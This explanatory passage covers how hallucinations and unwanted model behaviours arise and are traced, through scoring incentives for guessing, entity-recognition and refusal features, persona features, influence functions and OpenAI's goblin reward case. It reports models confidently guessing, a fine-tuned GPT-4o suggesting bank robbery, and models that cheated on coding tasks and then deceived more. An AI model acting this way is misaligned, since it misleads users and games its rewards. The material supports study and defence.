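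The bound also applies only to models that have had no training after pretraining. A model that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though its δ would be large. Later training could therefore remove these errors in principle. The second half of the argument is about why it often doesn't.

### How test scores reward guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for guessing is

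*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Guessing beats "I don't know" only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Cost of an error, *L* | Guessing pays if *p* is above | Expected score, *p* = 30% | Expected score, *p* = 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 |

Most tests score answers as in the first row. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, could give partial credit. Artificial Analysis's net score, described earlier, follows the second row. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this selects for guessing.

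Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this incentive on four models in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA and a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting the published scores for *L* = 1 from those for *L* = 0, so they may be off by a point.

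| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but lowered its accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

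Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. The improvement at zero penalty (*L* = 0) is less impressive than it sounds, because they used a different check there, which picked the better of two answers and never declined.

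### Objections to the incentive account

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting this check, but not that such scores caused the models to guess. Testing that would require training two models that differ only in how their answers are scored.

Some evidence also suggests that benchmarks aren't decisive. Leading developers compete on many of the same tests, but their models' hallucination rates differ widely in the Artificial Analysis figures given earlier, so other training decisions must matter a great deal.

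Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough either. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question. An instruction in the prompt therefore probably won't fully fix the problem.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so questions that state a scoring rule are less like real use. The scoring also does not allow for hedged answers such as "probably in the 1930s". It treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong load limit for a lift is far worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

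The account suggests an easy way to test a flagged answer. The team can ask the question again, adding that a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" loses none. If the model now mostly declines to answer, it was probably guessing. If it repeats the answer, it may have learned the false claim or be overconfident.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if its activations distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

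They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, to search for features that were active on one group of names but not the other. The best features separated the two groups in all four subjects. One of these was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

They then asked the version of Gemma trained for chat 100 questions about unknown names and altered the features as it answered:

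- When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost every question.
- When they turned up the known-name feature, it declined slightly less often.
- When they changed the weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name feature, it declined far less often.

The last result is good evidence that the model's refusals depend on this feature. The first is harder to interpret because the change was about twice as large as the activations. The change also made the model decline a question about a famous player, so leaving the feature turned up would be impractical in a chatbot. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

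### Tracing a false citation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called circuit tracing:

1. They build a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning.
2. For one prompt, they draw a graph of the features that contributed to the next token and of how those features affected each other.
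3. They alter the same features in the real model to test whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features in Claude appears to be active by default. When a name is familiar to the model, "known answer" features suppress them. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar to Claude, and it declined to answer when asked which sport he plays. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they turned them down in a question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

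This helped explain a real hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Claude recognised his name, even though it couldn't recall one of his papers. Turning these features down far enough made Claude decline to answer. The same mechanism could account for other invented references, since a well-known author may have many papers that the model can't recall.

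Circuit tracing doesn't always work this well. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement and covers subjects from poetry to medical diagnosis, so it isn't a success rate for tracing hallucinations. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. Turning up the "unknown name" features in the Michael Jordan question wasn't enough to make Claude decline to answer, and many other interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

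### A 2026 test in which prediction worked better than steering

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had an answer and questions that didn't. Just before a model begins its reply, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues calculated

Δ = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins a refusal.

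A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of +3.25 on one unanswerable question and answered it. Across all the models, the sign of Δ matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

Δ also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, so the models had useful information about which questions to decline. However, Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

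The team next identified the components that most affected Δ in each model, typically about 5% of the total. Some promoted answering and others, mostly in later layers, promoted refusing. Multiplying the output of the answer-promoting components by ten almost eliminated wrongful refusals, but multiplying that of the refusal-promoting ones, even by 1,000, hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers.

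This seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' result, in which one feature made a small model decline almost everything, but the interventions differed. Ferrando and colleagues added a signal whether or not the model had produced it, while Nguyen and colleagues could only amplify a signal that was already present. Nguyen and colleagues also chose components by how differently they behaved on the two kinds of question, so a "refusal-promoting" component may not push towards refusal on every unanswerable question.

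Training a small classifier on the components' activations worked better than amplifying the components. The classifier chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ did, with 2.5 times fewer wrongful refusals. It also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. For teams that can read a model's activations, using a separate classifier to decide when to decline currently looks more promising than turning features up or down.

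### A toxic persona learned from bad advice

A small amount of further training can also make a model abusive or malicious. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated why in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

A team at OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then tested the copies on 44 prompts about other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct answers to the same questions showed no such change, which is strong evidence that the wrong answers caused it.

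To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They measured the average activity of 2.1 million features on the test prompts and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They turned up each of these in the original model and selected the ten that produced the most malicious answers while keeping at least 90% of replies coherent.
3. They turned the ten down in the fine-tuned copies to see whether the malicious answers became rarer.
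4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers and recommend more illegal acts, but didn't make it less accurate. Turning it down suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned copies. A different feature, associated with sarcasm and satire, could make the model less accurate.

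The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, although the copies still scored 0% for malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could therefore use the feature as an early warning by checking it after each round of fine-tuning, before users see any bad answers.

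Further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious answers to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, which a team could miss if it retested only for malicious answers.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was unusually simple because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could produce it easily, and compared models before and after a short period of training. Their case also concerned malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice, so it is only indirect evidence about ordinary insults.

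### Screening training data with persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors apply a similar idea to chosen character traits. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can find the direction from only a written description of the trait. The software compares the model's activations when it displays the trait with its activations when it doesn't.

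To screen training data, the developer runs each example through the model and measures how far the activations lie along the vector. The developer then subtracts the same measurement for the model's own reply to the request. If the training reply scores 2.0 for malice and the model's own reply scores 0.5, training on that example would probably push the model towards malice. This can reveal harmful examples that a toxicity classifier would miss because they contain no offensive words.

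Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a deployed model, or subtract them from its activations to suppress a trait. They can instead add the vector during fine-tuning. Fitting the data then doesn't require changing the model's weights in that direction, so the model should be less likely to keep the trait once the developer removes the vector.

A high score is only a prediction about what training on an example will do. The developer can test it by fine-tuning one copy of the model without the flagged examples and another without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

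### Estimating the influence of each training example

Influence functions start from a particular output and work back to the training data. They estimate how the probability of the output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. For a flagged output *q* and a training example *z*, the influence is

*I*(*z*, *q*) = **g**(*q*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ **g**(*z*).

Here **g**(*q*) lists how much ln *p*(*q*), the output's log-probability, would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters, and **g**(*z*) does the same for the training example *z*. If the same changes would raise both log-probabilities, training on *z* probably made *q* more likely. The matrix **H** describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the parameters. An example has little influence if the rest of the data prevents the parameter changes that would make that example more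 likely.

Removing one of *n* training examples changes ln *p*(*q*) by about −*I*/*n*, where *I* is the example's influence. If a model was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples, removing one with an influence of 30 would lower ln *p*(*q*) by 0.005, which reduces the output's probability by about 0.5%. Removing 200 such examples would lower ln *p*(*q*) by about 1, so an output with a probability of 20% would drop to about 7%. This is why investigators usually look for groups of similar examples rather than a single one.

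A training example may influence an output without sharing any words with it. The text search described earlier for leaked personal data wouldn't connect bad car advice in the training data with a model's suggestion to rob a bank, but an influence estimate might.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, **H** would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, for example by treating each layer separately. Calculating **g**(*z*) for every training example takes roughly as much compute as going through all the data once in training. A team can avoid most of this computation by calculating **g**(*z*) only for a shortlist, such as the examples added since the last good version.

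The estimates can also be wrong, because the formula assumes that training had converged and that each removal is a small change, and neither is quite true of a large model. A team can check the estimates directly by retraining without the most influential examples and measuring how often the failure occurs. As with persona vectors, it needs a comparison run with the same number of random examples removed, and it should repeat both runs because training results vary. This is practical for a short fine-tuning run, but repeating a model's full pretraining for each flag would be far too expensive.

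### How a reward made ChatGPT talk about goblins

A behaviour can also come from the reward used in reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's answers and trains it to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one such reward gave its models a strange verbal habit. The habit was mostly harmless, but a company could trace a toxic phrase or an invented citation in the same way.

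After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company noticed but wasn't alarmed. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

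OpenAI had applied that reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. One likely reason is that the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers were then used for further training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

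In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

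The evidence that the reward contributed to the goblin mentions is strong, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained without it. Mentions fell after the company retired the personality, but doing so also removed the prompt that encouraged them, so the drop doesn't show how much of it was due to the reward.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that rewards can cause serious failures. They trained copies of the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one subject, and the copies became increasingly malicious on unrelated prompts. Some mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. In a more realistic test, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but deceived and hallucinated more. Developers investigating a rise in false statements should therefore also check rewards unrelated to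 factual accuracy.
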